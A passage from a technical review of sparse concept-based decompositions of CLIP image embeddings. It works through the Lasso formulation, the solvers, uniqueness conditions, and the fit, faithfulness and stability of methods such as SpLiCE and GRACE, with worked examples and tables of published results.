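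But equal distances don't show that the displacements have the same direction. Liu and colleagues centred CLIP embeddings and reduced the distance between the two means by 97%, from 0.686 to 0.020, but a standard score for generated captions stayed at 0.250. Matching images and captions still had an average cosine distance of 0.685, which is a cosine of about 0.32, or an angle of roughly 72 degrees. Liu and colleagues define this distance on embeddings that are already centred, so their statement that centring left it unchanged is true by definition. At that angle, a caption's vector alone accounts for only about 10% of the squared length of its image's vector. Some of the remainder may be content that the caption doesn't mention, and a list of concepts fitted to the image can do better than one caption.

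Closing the gap further doesn't always help, either. *Cross-Modal Redundancy and the Geometry of Vision-Language Embeddings* (2026) reports that matching the means left the image and text distributions visibly different. A concept-based method matched the distributions but was worse at retrieving the right item. In *When Modality Gap Reduction Fails* (2026), moving the means together steadily shrank the gap on ten datasets, but zero-shot accuracy eventually fell. SpLiCE should avoid this drop in accuracy because it restores the image mean before classifying.

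Other methods match more than the means. *Text-Only Training for Image Captioning with Retrieval Augmentation and Modality Gap Correction* (2025) also matches the standard deviation of each coordinate, although the result then depends on CLIP's arbitrary axes. GRACE, the method in *A General Concept-based Decomposition for Vision-Language Embeddings*, learns an orthogonal matrix that turns all the concept vectors towards the images while preserving the angles between concepts. It is trained only to make each rebuilt embedding closest to its own original and to preserve the cosines between images, so the rebuilt embeddings don't have to match the originals exactly. A softmax produces the weights, so they are positive and add up to one, but none is exactly zero.

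*SCoCCA* (Gordon, Levi and Gilboa, 2026) uses canonical correlation analysis, which centres each modality, rescales it so that it varies equally in all directions, then finds the directions along which images and texts correlate most strongly. On 500 ImageNet classes, its reconstructions had an average cosine similarity of 0.99 with the original embeddings, compared with 0.58 for SpLiCE, and its zero-shot accuracy was 0.74, compared with 0.48. These results are not directly comparable, because SCoCCA's weights can be negative and its accuracy was highest when only about half of them were zero. Its ten largest concepts accounted for 30% of the squared weight, compared with 89% for SpLiCE. SCoCCA also needs labelled images to name its atoms, while SpLiCE does not.

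On this evidence, centring produces a readable list of concepts but not a close approximation of the embedding. Closer approximations have so far required many more terms, extra training, or changes to CLIP itself. Liu and colleagues changed CLIP and cut the gap between text and image embeddings by 66.6%, with a 4.84% drop in accuracy, but a decomposition of their model would explain the modified CLIP rather than the one people already use.

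### From the shortest list to a solvable problem

Ideally, one would find the shortest list whose sum points in nearly the same direction as the image:

minimise ‖w‖₀ subject to cos(z, Cw) ≥ 1 − ε and w ≥ 0.

Here ‖w‖₀ is the number of nonzero weights and ε is a small tolerance. Trying every set of ten words from 15,000 would mean testing about 10³⁵ combinations. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello, 2026) notes that sparse coding with a limit on the number of nonzero weights is NP-hard, so no known method solves it efficiently in general.

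Bhalla and colleagues reach a solvable version in three changes. First, they replace the count of nonzero weights with a penalty on ‖w‖₁, which for nonnegative weights is just their sum. The problem becomes to maximise cos(z, Cw) − λ‖w‖₁, where λ sets the price of weight. Second, they replace the cosine with a squared distance. Two vectors x and y of length one satisfy ‖x − y‖² = 2 − 2x·y, so raising the cosine by some amount lowers the squared distance by twice as much. To keep the balance, the penalty has to double as well, which is where the 2 in the final formula comes from. Third, they stop requiring Cw to have length one:

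minimise ‖Cw − z‖² + 2λ‖w‖₁ over w ≥ 0.

This is a nonnegative Lasso, a standard convex problem in statistics. The third change makes the problem convex and also allows the penalty to shorten the list. If only the direction of Cw counted, one could shrink all the weights by the same factor without changing the cosine, bringing the penalty close to zero without removing any concepts. When the length of Cw also counts, shrinking the weights this way reduces accuracy.

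The relaxed problem also gives the user less control, because they set a penalty λ and can no longer require a given cosine similarity, as they could in the ideal problem. In practice, users try several values of λ and look at the lengths of the resulting concept lists.

### A worked example with "dog" and "grass"

Suppose the dictionary contains the atoms "dog" and "grass", each of length one and at right angles to each other. The centred image is z = 0.8 dog + 0.6 grass, and λ = 0.1. The objective then separates into one part for each weight:

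(w_dog − 0.8)² + 0.2 w_dog + (w_grass − 0.6)² + 0.2 w_grass.

Setting the derivative of the first part to zero gives 2(w_dog − 0.8) + 0.2 = 0, so w_dog = 0.7. Similarly, w_grass = 0.5. When the atoms are perpendicular, each weight is the atom's similarity to z minus λ, or zero if that difference is negative.

If we add a third atom, "ocean", with a cosine of −0.1 with both "dog" and "grass", its similarity to z is −0.08 − 0.06 = −0.14. Its weight is zero because any positive weight would increase both the error and the penalty.

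The reconstruction is 0.7 dog + 0.5 grass, which has length 0.86. Dividing by this length gives about 0.81 dog + 0.58 grass, whose cosine with z is 0.9997. The table shows the effect of raising λ.

| λ | Weight of "dog" | Weight of "grass" | Length of Cw | Cosine with z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 1.00 | 1.000 |
| 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.86 | 0.9997 |
| 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.58 | 0.995 |
| 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.32 | 0.949 |
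| 0.6 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.20 | 0.800 |
| 0.8 | 0 | 0 | 0 | undefined |

A larger λ shortens the list but also distorts the proportions. "Dog" is 1.3 times as strong as "grass" in the image but three times as strong in the list at λ = 0.5, because the penalty subtracts the same amount from both weights. The weights are therefore a poor measure of the relative amounts of two concepts. Statisticians commonly correct this by refitting the selected atoms without the penalty, which here restores 0.8 and 0.6 as long as both atoms are still selected.

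The reconstruction's shrinking length matters for step 5 of the centring procedure. Bhalla and colleagues describe normalising the reconstruction before adding back the image mean, but their printed formula, like Lin and colleagues', adds μ_img directly to Cw. At λ = 0.5, Cw has a length of only 0.32 and the mean about 0.55. Without the first normalisation, the mean would therefore dominate, giving all images similar embeddings and, to some extent, similar predictions.

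Real atoms overlap, so the rule applies to what the other atoms leave unexplained. At the solution, every atom with a positive weight has a dot product of exactly λ with the residual z − Cw, and every atom with zero weight has a dot product of at most λ. Programmers can easily check their output against these conditions. Overlap can also give a positive weight to an atom whose similarity to the image is negative. Suppose one atom has a weight of 0.7, and a second has a cosine of −0.1 with the image and −0.3 with the first atom. While the second atom's weight is zero, its dot product with the residual is −0.1 + 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.11, just above λ = 0.1, so it gets a small positive weight. The second atom cancels an unwanted part of the first, but a reader would wrongly take it for something in the picture.

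### The same λ means different things in different papers

The form of the objective varies slightly between papers, so the same λ can have different effects. A convenient way to compare values is to convert each λ to the similarity to z that an atom must exceed to be selected when no other atoms have been.

| Source | Objective | Similarity needed |
|---|---|---|
| Bhalla and colleagues | ‖Cw − z‖² + 2λ‖w‖₁ | λ |
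| *What Does Prompt Learning Change?* | ½‖Cw − z‖² + λ‖w‖₁ | λ |
| Lin and colleagues | ‖Cw − z‖² + λ‖w‖₁ | λ/2 |
| Lasso in scikit-learn, with d coordinates | ‖Cw − z‖²/(2d) + α‖w‖₁ | dα |

The first two objectives are equivalent. ICED omits the factor of 2, so its setting of 0.35 corresponds to 0.175 in SpLiCE's formula. Rocchi and colleagues omit the 2 even when they restate SpLiCE's objective.

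The last row is easy to get wrong when coding the method. Bhalla and colleagues solve the problem with the Python library scikit-learn and report penalties of around 0.2 to 0.3. Passing 0.25 directly as α, with 512 coordinates, would mean that a concept needs a similarity above 128 to get a nonzero weight. Cosine similarity can't exceed 1, so every weight would be zero. For λ = 0.25, the correct α is 0.25/512, or about 0.0005.

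Even on a common scale, λ alone doesn't determine the number of nonzero weights, which also depends on the dictionary and the data. Bhalla and colleagues got 5 to 20 nonzero weights on most datasets with penalties of 0.2 to 0.3. With λ = 0.01, *What Does Prompt Learning Change?* got about 450 nonzero weights for its learned prompts and a cosine of 0.98. Reporting the number of nonzero weights and the cosine along with λ is safer.

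### Three ways to compute the weights

The Lasso solver in scikit-learn uses coordinate descent, which applies the dog-and-grass rule to one atom at a time. It starts from w = 0. For atom j, it computes the part of z that the other atoms leave unexplained, takes the dot product of that part with c_j, and subtracts λ. It then sets w_j to the result, or to zero if the result is negative. It cycles through the atoms until the weights stop changing. The solver has an option that keeps the weights nonnegative.

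A second method updates all the weights together. Gordon and colleagues describe it for weights of either sign, under the name ISTA. The nonnegative version repeats

w ← max(0, w + γCᵀ(z − Cw) − γλ),

where the step size γ is one divided by the square of C's largest singular value, the most by which C can stretch a vector. This takes only a few lines of code.

For large collections of images, Bhalla and colleagues use ADMM, the alternating direction method of multipliers, which runs on a graphics card and handles many images at once. It keeps two copies of the weights. One copy, w, fits the image, while the other, v, is sparse and nonnegative. A third vector, u, accumulates the difference between them. Starting from v = u = 0, each pass makes three updates:

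1. w ← (2CᵀC + ρI)⁻¹(2Cᵀz + ρ(v − u))
2. v ← max(0, w + u − 2λ/ρ)
3. u ← u + w − v

ρ controls how strongly the solver penalizes differences between the two copies, w and v. Bhalla and colleagues set it to 5 and stop when both ‖w − v‖ and ρ times the latest change in v are below 0.0001. On batches of 1,024 images, this took fewer than 1,000 passes, and the results on CIFAR100 were about the same as with the Lasso solver. The final list should come from v, because only v contains exact zeros.

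The updates printed in the paper's appendix differ from these in two places, apparently by mistake. The first update contains 2Cw, which has the wrong dimensions, instead of 2Cᵀz. The second uses a threshold of λ/ρ, which would halve the penalty. The dog-and-grass example is a good test of the code. With ρ = 5 and λ = 0.1, the first pass gives v ≈ (0.19, 0.13), and each later pass closes two sevenths of the remaining distance to (0.7, 0.5).

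The matrix in the first update is the same for every image, so one inverts it only once. With 15,000 concepts it has 225 million entries, or about 0.9 gigabytes. A standard identity avoids storing it:

(2CᵀC + ρI)⁻¹ = (1/ρ)[I − Cᵀ(CCᵀ + (ρ/2)I)⁻¹C].

The only inverse on the right is of a matrix with 512 rows and columns.

### When there is only one right list

The solver reaches the lowest possible value of the objective, but more than one set of weights w may attain it. These solutions all give the same reconstruction Cw, yet they can use different words to produce it, which is a problem when the words serve as the explanation.

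The classical theory starts with exact solutions of Cw = z. The spark of C is the smallest number of linearly dependent atoms, meaning atoms whose weighted sum is zero for some weights that are not all zero. *An Improved Lower Bound of The Spark With Application* (2012) restates the basic theorem that a solution with fewer nonzero weights than half the spark is the unique sparsest solution. If two different solutions both had so few nonzero weights, their difference would give a weighted sum of zero using fewer atoms than the spark, which contradicts the definition of the spark.

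The spark is hard to compute, so people usually work with the mutual coherence M, the largest absolute cosine between two different atoms. Donoho and Elad showed in 2003 that a solution with k nonzero weights is the unique sparsest one if

k < ½(1 + 1/M).

For the theorem to cover a list of ten concepts, every pair of atoms must have an absolute cosine below 1/19, or about 0.05. Word dictionaries far exceed this limit. SpLiCE's pruning allows cosines up to 0.9, and at that level the theorem covers only lists of a single word. Centring lowers many of the cosines, but a word and its negation typically remain close enough to limit the guarantee to one word. No vocabulary of 15,000 words in 512 dimensions could extend the guarantee beyond 12 concepts, because the Welch bound puts the largest absolute cosine between its atoms at 0.043 or more.

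*New and Improved Conditions for Uniqueness of Sparsest Solutions* (Zhao, 2012) shows that one can relax the coherence condition when few pairs of atoms reach the maximum coherence. This helps if a dictionary has one unusually close pair. But a vocabulary with families of related words has many pairs almost as close, so the gain is likely to be small.

Another condition, the restricted isometry property, requires that ‖Cw‖² stay within a factor of 1 ± δ of ‖w‖² for every sufficiently sparse w, with δ small. In effect, the atoms in any small set must be nearly perpendicular to one another. Two near-synonyms with a cosine of 0.9 violate this. With weights of 1 and −1, ‖w‖² is 2 but ‖Cw‖² is only 0.2, so δ is at least 0.9. Checking the property for every combination of atoms is impractical, so Nelson and colleagues test it only on combinations that occur in the data. If it holds for those, the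 weights for that data are still nearly unique. One could apply the same test to SpLiCE's lists.

Nonnegativity can also make the solution unique. Bruckstein, Elad and Zibulevsky proved in 2008 that if some direction has a positive dot product with every atom, then a sufficiently sparse nonnegative solution is the only nonnegative solution. Ordinary nonnegative least squares would then find it without a penalty. Uncentred word vectors probably meet the dot-product condition because they lie in a cone, but centred ones cannot, because a positive combination of them sums to zero. Adding any positive multiple of that combination's coefficients to the weights w leaves Cw unchanged, so nonnegative solutions are never unique. Centring makes images reachable but removes this guarantee, so a penalty is needed to select among the solutions.

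Exact ties in the Lasso are rare with real embeddings, but when the dictionary contains near-synonyms, small changes in the image can produce large changes in the concept weights. Suppose "dog" and "hound" have a cosine of 0.9, λ is 0.1, and an image has a similarity of 0.80 to "dog" and 0.77 to "hound". The weights are then 0.51 for "dog" and 0.21 for "hound". If the similarity to "hound" rises to 0.83, the weights become 0.23 and 0.53, which reverses their order but barely changes their total. The combined weight of a group of near-synonyms is therefore more trustworthy than the weight of any one of them. *What Does Prompt Learning Change?* warns that this kind of substitution may account for some of the changes it measures, and Lin and colleagues conclude from their analysis that heavily overlapping concepts make selective unlearning harder.

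## Checking whether the concept list describes the embedding

If the penalty is low enough, the solver usually returns a list of concepts even for a random vector, so a plausible list is not enough to justify an edit. Three properties are worth checking before an edit. Fit is how closely the weighted sum reproduces the embedding. Faithfulness is how well the rebuilt embedding preserves the original's predictions. Stability is whether nearly identical images get nearly the same concepts.

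### Good predictions from a poor fit

SpLiCE's words often reproduce an embedding no better than random vectors do, as measured by cosine similarity. Bhalla and colleagues nevertheless found that zero-shot accuracy held up well with 20 to 35 concepts per image. On SUN397, a scene dataset, SpLiCE scored 0.66 and the original embeddings scored 0.67. Both scored 0.96 on STL10, which has ten classes of common objects. The loss was larger on VOC 2007, from 0.92 to 0.83.

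A poor fit can give good predictions because a classifier uses only part of the embedding. Let t_a and t_b be the text embeddings of two class names. CLIP ranks class a above class b when (t_a − t_b)·z is positive. An error in the rebuilt embedding can change that ranking only if its component along t_a − t_b is large enough to reverse the sign. With ten classes, these difference vectors span at most 9 of the 512 dimensions, so an error confined to the other 503 has no effect on the labels. The difference vectors for ImageNet's 1,000 classes probably span all 512, in which case almost any error affects some pair of classes. The number of classes can't fully explain the loss in accuracy, though, because SUN397, with 397 classes, lost less than VOC 2007, with 20.

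Bhalla and colleagues also report that SpLiCE recovers all of CLIP's accuracy with 512 concepts per image. This is weak evidence that the words describe the embedding. By Carathéodory's theorem, any 512-dimensional vector that is a nonnegative weighted sum of atoms can be written with at most 512 of them, even if the atoms are random. On CIFAR100, the 512-concept version scored 0.768, compared with 0.750 for CLIP, so it must have changed some of the predicted labels.

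Trained classifiers are even less sensitive. Bhalla and colleagues trained a linear classifier on CLIP's own CIFAR100 embeddings and tested it on SpLiCE's. It scored 0.96 with 3 concepts per image and 0.97 with 117. These scores are too close to show which list describes the embedding better.

### What the list leaves out

Bhalla and colleagues think the cosine similarity is poor because the second of their four conditions, that CLIP encodes only the concepts in an image, doesn't hold. They think CLIP also encodes non-semantic content, which a list of words cannot reproduce and classification doesn't require.

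There is good evidence that CLIP encodes such content. *Processing and acquisition traces in visual encoders* (2025) trained linear classifiers on the frozen embeddings of CLIP-like models. The classifiers detected JPEG compression, sharpening and resizing in ImageNet pictures with over 80% accuracy. Encoders trained on images alone generally did worst on these tasks.

But a linear classifier can pick up a signal that is a tiny part of the vector, so the result doesn't show how much of the missing content is of this kind. At the average cosine of 0.58 that Gordon and colleagues measured for SpLiCE on ImageNet classes, the reconstruction leaves out about two thirds of the embedding's squared length.

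Zhao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Structure in CLIP Embeddings*, offer another explanation, that the vocabulary lacks some of the concepts CLIP uses. Suppose that a set of embeddings, the rows of a matrix A, equals Z\*C\*ᵀ, where the columns of C\* are k true concepts and Z\* holds their amounts in each image. Suppose also that no linear combination of the word vectors comes within a distance δ of C\*. Zhao and colleagues prove that the total error of any reconstruction from the words is then at least σ_k(Z\*)·δ, where σ_k(Z\*) is the smallest singular value of Z\*. This value is large when every true concept varies a lot across the images.

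The theorem has little relevance to SpLiCE, whose 15,000 words almost certainly span all 512 dimensions. Each true concept then exactly equals some combination of them, so δ is zero, and SpLiCE's error comes from allowing only a few words, each with a positive weight. The theorem is more relevant to ICED, whose 500 concepts are too few to span the space.

In a more informative experiment from the same paper, Zhao and colleagues learned a set of concepts from ImageNet embeddings using singular value decomposition, followed by a rotation that makes the weights sparser. These concepts reproduced the embeddings much more closely than SpLiCE did with a similar number. The learned concepts had an advantage because they can have negative weights and were fitted to the same images. Still, a few directions shared by all images could not have captured noise that was different in every image. Much of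 what SpLiCE misses therefore probably has a regular structure, which might be photographic style or meaning.

### Whether the predictions stay the same

If SpLiCE left out only camera settings and similar details, an image's predicted label would rarely change after reconstruction. Faithfulness checks this by comparing the predictions from the rebuilt embedding with those from the original, whether or not they are correct. Accuracy is a poor check because two models that are each right on 60% of images could agree on as few as 20%, if their correct answers overlap as little as possible.

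*A General Concept-based Decomposition for Vision-Language Embeddings* made this comparison for SpLiCE and for its own method, GRACE. Instead of solving a separate problem for each image, GRACE trains one mapping on a large collection and applies it to every image:

1. Compute the cosine between the image's embedding and every concept's text embedding.
2. Multiply each cosine by a number between 0 and 1, which a small network calculates from the image's embedding. This reduces the weight of synonyms that would otherwise all score high.
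3. Turn the results into weights w with a softmax.
4. Add up the weighted concept vectors and rotate the sum by a learned orthogonal matrix Q. The rebuilt embedding is z̃ = wᵀCQ, with one concept per row of C.

For a batch of images, training minimises

−Σᵢ log[exp(z̃ᵢ·zᵢ/τ) / Σₖ exp(z̃ᵢ·zₖ/τ)] + ‖Z̃Z̃ᵀ − ZZᵀ‖².

The first term makes each rebuilt embedding more similar to its own original than to any other. In the second, the rows of Z and Z̃ are the original and rebuilt embeddings, so ZZᵀ is a table of the cosine between every pair of images in the batch. Penalising any change in that table preserves the distances between images. Two further terms encourage sparse weights and give images of the same class similar weights.

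CLIP's accuracy on ImageNet fell from 61.92% to 42.91% with SpLiCE's reconstructions and to 48.04% with GRACE's. Faithfulness was 51.33 for SpLiCE and 60.15 for GRACE. If these scores are the percentage of images that keep their predicted label, SpLiCE changed about 49% of the predictions but lowered accuracy by only 19 points, so many of the changes must have replaced a wrong label with another wrong label or with the right one. SpLiCE therefore loses some content that affects the predicted label.

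The retest also covered EXPLAIN-R, from *Advancing Interpretability of CLIP Representations with Concept Surrogate Model* (2025), the paper that supplied the definition of faithfulness. EXPLAIN-R builds a substitute for the embedding from concept vectors and trains it to imitate CLIP's similarities. It normally takes the concepts from captions generated by a separate model, but the retest also included a version that uses the concepts with the highest cosine similarity to the image.

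| Faithfulness on | SpLiCE | GRACE | EXPLAIN-R, captions | EXPLAIN-R, cosines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 51.33 | 60.15 | 50.19 | 67.72 |
| Food101 (dishes) | 51.80 | 66.83 | 45.81 | 61.03 |
| Flowers102 (flower species) | 26.12 | 41.78 | 16.59 | 35.00 |
| EgoMCQ (choosing one of five video clips) | 70.36 | 77.86 | 63.70 | 73.94 |
| Charades-Ego (actions in videos) | 29.70 | 35.15 | 25.92 | 44.50 |

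GRACE was more faithful than SpLiCE on every task. Training on ImageNet pictures and their class labels gave GRACE an advantage on ImageNet, but its lead over SpLiCE was larger on Food101 and Flowers102, which it had not trained on. EXPLAIN-R with cosines was more faithful than GRACE on ImageNet and Charades-Ego.

A more accurate method does not always give a more faithful concept list. EXPLAIN-R with captions had higher ImageNet accuracy than GRACE, at 50.77%, but its faithfulness was ten points lower. A captioning model may recognise an object that CLIP gets wrong, which improves the label but makes the list a worse description of CLIP.

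GRACE's results also help explain SpLiCE's poor fit. When GRACE used the word vectors without rotating them, its faithfulness on EgoMCQ was 67.08 instead of 77.86. So the same concepts can describe an embedding much better once their directions match those of the images. But GRACE doesn't centre its embeddings, so SpLiCE may already get some of the same gain from centring.

### Why the published figures differ

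SpLiCE's accuracy fell by one point on SUN397 in its own paper and by 19 points on ImageNet in the GRACE retest. Ozdemir, Christensen and colleagues (2026) found even larger losses in *Explaining CLIP Zero-shot Predictions Through Concepts*. They ran SpLiCE's official code at its default settings on the ResNet-50 version of CLIP. They split each dataset's classes into two groups, to test a method that trains on only one group, and took the harmonic mean of the two groups' accuracies.

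| Test | Dataset | CLIP | SpLiCE | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bhalla and colleagues, OpenCLIP ViT-B/32 | STL10 (objects) | 0.96 | 0.96 | 100% |
| | SUN397 (scenes) | 0.67 | 0.66 | 99% |
| | Caltech101 (objects) | 0.90 | 0.86 | 96% |
| | VOC 2007 (objects) | 0.92 | 0.83 | 90% |
| GRACE retest, CLIP ViT-B/32 | ImageNet | 0.62 | 0.43 | 69% |
| Ozdemir and colleagues, CLIP ResNet-50 | Places365 (scenes) | 0.362 | 0.282 | 78% |
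| | CIFAR100 | 0.408 | 0.270 | 66% |
| | ImageNet | 0.530 | 0.300 | 57% |
| | CUB (bird species) | 0.474 | 0.070 | 15% |

Differences between the datasets explain some of the disagreement between the figures. Scenes have names that are common words, like "kitchen", and SpLiCE did comparatively well in both papers that tested it on scenes. It did worst on bird species, whose names are mostly absent from a list of common words. The difference between two bird species is semantic, so this result is further evidence that SpLiCE loses semantic content too.

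The vocabulary explains only part of the loss. In the main GRACE retest, SpLiCE used words from LAION captions and GRACE used words from ImageNet captions. When GRACE also used LAION words, its ImageNet accuracy (47.36%) and faithfulness (59.87) barely changed, and its mapping was still 8.5 points more faithful than SpLiCE's.

The length of the list also matters, because accuracy generally rises with the number of concepts. Bhalla and colleagues got the results in the table with 20 to 35 concepts, but their main experiments used 5 to 20. The GRACE paper gives SpLiCE's list length only for video, where it was about 40. GRACE's lists can be long. With a vocabulary of 2,139 words for video, its 50 largest weights added up to only 0.73 of the total, so the top ten words show a reader only a small part of what the reconstruction uses. Some of GRACE's advantage may come from using more words.

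The version of CLIP used as the backbone also makes a difference. On CIFAR100, the OpenCLIP model that Bhalla and colleagues used scored 0.750 before any decomposition, while the ResNet-50 model scored 0.408. A weaker model probably places more images close to the boundary between two classes, where a small error is enough to change their labels.

Published averages of faithfulness don't transfer well, so before making an edit it is better to measure faithfulness on the model, vocabulary and images involved. The comparison takes little work because it needs only the two embeddings and the class names.

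### Whether each concept carries its own content

A faithful reconstruction can still be hard to edit if information about one subject is spread over hundreds of words. The GRACE paper measured this spread on first-person videos. It trained sparse linear classifiers to predict, from the concept weights alone, which of 25 activities, such as cooking, a video showed. It then looked at how much each classifier relied on each concept.

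Disentanglement is high when each concept helps to predict only one activity. For each concept, it is one minus the entropy of the concept's importance across activities. Completeness is calculated for each activity, across concepts, and is high when a few concepts are enough to predict the activity.

| Measure | SpLiCE | GRACE |
|---|---|---|
| Average precision of the predictions | 86.1 | 73.3 |
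| Disentanglement | 8.9 | 53.9 |
| Completeness | 18.3 | 93.8 |
| Number of concepts the classifiers used | 633.2 | 27.8 |

SpLiCE's weights predicted the activity better, so they contained more information about it, but that information was spread over far more words. Removing everything about cooking from SpLiCE's lists would therefore mean changing many weights that also matter for other activities. GRACE's disentanglement score was 53.4 without its training term for videos of the same category, so that term contributed little to its better scores.

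A perfect disentanglement score would not be desirable, however, because the measure penalises a method for using "knife" in both cooking and woodwork, even though it belongs in both. The two methods' weights also differ in scale, which affects the classifiers' sparsity penalty and may account for some of the gap.

The paper's other test sets the weight of one concept found by the method to zero, rescales the remaining weights, and measures how far the similarity between two similar videos falls. In the examples shown, SpLiCE's score dropped sharply, while GRACE's barely changed. The paper treats GRACE's smaller drop as better because the videos still have the same location, subject and objects. It gives only example pairs, with no average over the dataset.

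For editing, the result could equally count against GRACE. If removing a concept changes almost nothing, the concept may have been unimportant, or the other weights may still encode its content, and someone trying to remove the concept needs to know which.

Kumar (2025), in *Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations*, argues more generally that tests based on deleting concepts don't properly measure faithfulness. Kumar instead uses a simple linear model to predict the classifier's output from the concepts, and measures the error over all the classes rather than only the top one. Many visually convincing explanations were unfaithful by this measure. Comparing all the classes makes sense for SpLiCE as well. The score for class k is the dot product of the class vector t_k with the embedding z, so replacing z with the rebuilt embedding ẑ changes that score by t_k·(ẑ − z).

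### Whether the same words come back

*What Does Prompt Learning Change?* provides the most direct evidence on stability, although its method, PromptSpLiCE, decomposes CLIP's text prompts instead of images. CoOp replaces the words "A photo of a" with vectors trained on 16 labelled images per class. The resulting prompt classifies better but no longer corresponds to a readable sentence. PromptSpLiCE uses the same 10,000 words to decompose each class's prompt before and after this training.

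The learned prompts needed about 450 words to reach a cosine of 0.98. Both the prompts and the dictionary come from CLIP's text encoder, so the modality gap can't explain why so many words were needed. According to the paper, 450 terms are not a concise explanation, and a good fit for the whole list doesn't show that its top ten terms are faithful.

On average over 11 datasets, only 1.6 of the top 10 words before training were still in the top 10 afterwards, and 6.8 had fallen below 100th place. For the satellite-image class "Annual Crop Land", "farmland" and "crops" dropped off the list, while "defend" and "baseman" were added. Pet breeds had the most stable lists, with an average of 3.1 words remaining in the top 10.

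Some of the change must come from training the prompts. On the satellite dataset, training raised accuracy by 60.3 percentage points, so the embeddings had clearly changed. Across the 11 datasets, the size of the change in the weights had a correlation of 0.64 with the gain in accuracy, though the satellite data may account for much of that. But the paper warns that some of the change may also come from correlated words replacing one another. To separate the two causes, one could run a control that decomposes "A photo of a dog" and "A picture of a dog", which mean the same thing, and count how many of the top ten words they share. For images, one could crop or recompress the picture slightly and decompose it again.

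Learned dictionaries have a more basic problem, because their atoms can change between training runs. In *Archetypal SAE*, Fel, Lubana and colleagues (2025) trained the same sparse autoencoder four times on features from DINOv2, a vision model, changing only the random seed. After matching the atoms across runs as closely as possible, they found an average cosine similarity of about 0.5. They take this to mean, as a first approximation, that half the concepts recur and the other half are new. A fixed vocabulary rules out this instability, but it doesn't guarantee stable weights, as Nelson and colleagues prove for some dictionaries.

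### How a synonym survives deletion

The earlier example with "dog" and "grass" shows how instability undermines an edit. With λ = 0.1, the image had weights of 0.7 for "dog" and 0.5 for "grass". Now add the word "lawn" to the dictionary, with a cosine of 0.95 with "grass". The rest of its vector lies along a third axis e, at right angles to the other two:

lawn = 0.95 grass + 0.312 e.

Give the image a small component of 0.1 on the same axis, so that z = 0.8 dog + 0.6 grass + 0.1 e. Its length is now 1.005, close enough to one to leave it alone. The dot product of z with "grass" is 0.6, and with "lawn" it is 0.95 × 0.6 + 0.312 × 0.1 = 0.6012. Both words must again have a dot product of λ with the residual, which gives two equations:

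w_grass + 0.95 w_lawn = 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5

0.95 w_grass + w_lawn = 0.6012 − 0.1 = 0.5012

The solution is w_grass ≈ 0.24 and w_lawn ≈ 0.27, so the single weight of 0.50 has split almost evenly between the two words. The weight on "dog" stays at 0.7.

Now delete "grass" by setting its weight to zero. The remaining "lawn" still contributes 0.95 × 0.27 ≈ 0.26 in the direction of "grass", where the two words together had contributed 0.5. About half the content is still there, although the word has gone from the list. The proportion depends heavily on the image's small third component:

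| Component of z along e | Weight of "grass" | Weight of "lawn" | Grass content left after deleting "grass" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0 | 0% |
| 0.05 | 0.40 | 0.11 | 21% |
| 0.10 | 0.24 | 0.27 | 51% |
| 0.15 | 0.09 | 0.43 | 82% |
| 0.20 | 0 | 0.53 | 100% |

The image embeddings in the first and last rows have a cosine similarity of 0.98, yet deleting "grass" removes all of the content from one and none from the other. An edit that works on one photograph of a field may therefore fail on a similar one.

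SpLiCE would normally drop one of two words this similar, because it prunes its vocabulary at a cosine of 0.9. This reduces the problem but doesn't eliminate it. If "lawn" had a cosine of exactly 0.9 with "grass" and the image's third component were 0.1, about a third of the content would remain after the deletion.

Solving again without the suspect word exposes the problem even when the fit is good. In the example, removing "grass" from the dictionary raises the weight of "lawn" from 0.27 to 0.50. This restores 95% of the content in the direction of "grass", and the cosine with z falls only from 0.9997 to 0.996. When a neighbouring word compensates in this way, the edit has to include that word too.

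### What human judgements can check

Bhalla and colleagues also tested whether people find the lists helpful. They showed participants 20 random ImageNet pictures that the models had classified correctly, each with the top six concepts from two methods. Participants rated the concepts from 1 to 5 for relevance to the picture, relevance to the prediction, and informativeness. SpLiCE scored significantly higher than two concept bottleneck methods on relevance to the picture and informativeness. The paper doesn't state how many people took part.

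This supports SpLiCE as a way of describing pictures. But the participants saw only the picture and the words, so they couldn't know what the embedding contained. A list that someone wrote by looking at the photograph might score just as well. The study also used only correctly classified pictures, which excluded cases where CLIP represents a picture differently from how a person sees it. An explanation would be most useful in those cases.

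EXPLAIN-R shows that a convincing concept list isn't necessarily faithful to the embedding. People in its user study found its explanations more relevant, complete and useful. But in the GRACE retest, its caption-based version was less faithful than SpLiCE on the five classification and video tasks in the table above. It was more faithful than SpLiCE on the task of finding the right caption for a photograph.

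The GRACE paper compared concept weights with human judgements of similarity. It used ConVisBench, a set of 610 video pairs that people had rated from 1 to 5 for similarity in action, subjects, objects, location and order of events. The distance between two videos' GRACE weights had an average rank correlation of 0.563 with these ratings, compared with 0.509 for SpLiCE's weights. The original model scored 0.517, but on a different measure that compared each video with the other's caption.

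GRACE's largest lead over SpLiCE was on subjects and location, while SpLiCE did better on objects. GRACE was also trained to give similar weights to videos of the same kind of activity, which may have helped it.

A concept list that agrees more with people can also be less faithful to the model. The GRACE paper compared several ways of mapping the word vectors to the video embeddings, using a smaller vocabulary. Leaving the word vectors unchanged gave the highest correlation with human ratings, 0.539, but a faithfulness of 67.08 on EgoMCQ. A small neural network raised faithfulness to 80.37 but lowered the correlation to 0.479. GRACE's rotation was between the two on both measures, with a faithfulness of 77.86 and a correlation of 0.510.

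## What goes wrong when a multimodal language model writes the vocabulary

The tests so far started with a given vocabulary. In ICED, a multimodal language model writes the vocabulary from the forget set, so its omissions and errors affect the dictionary before the solver starts. Most of the evidence on such mistakes comes from concept bottleneck models, for which language models have been writing concept lists for several years. Those results apply only partly to ICED, because the language models were usually given only class names, while ICED's model is given the photographs.

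### Visible things that have no word

A description of a photograph always leaves something out. One written by a language model may include an aeroplane and a runway but not the fence in front of them. ICED then drops infrequent phrases, which removes more of the background from the vocabulary.

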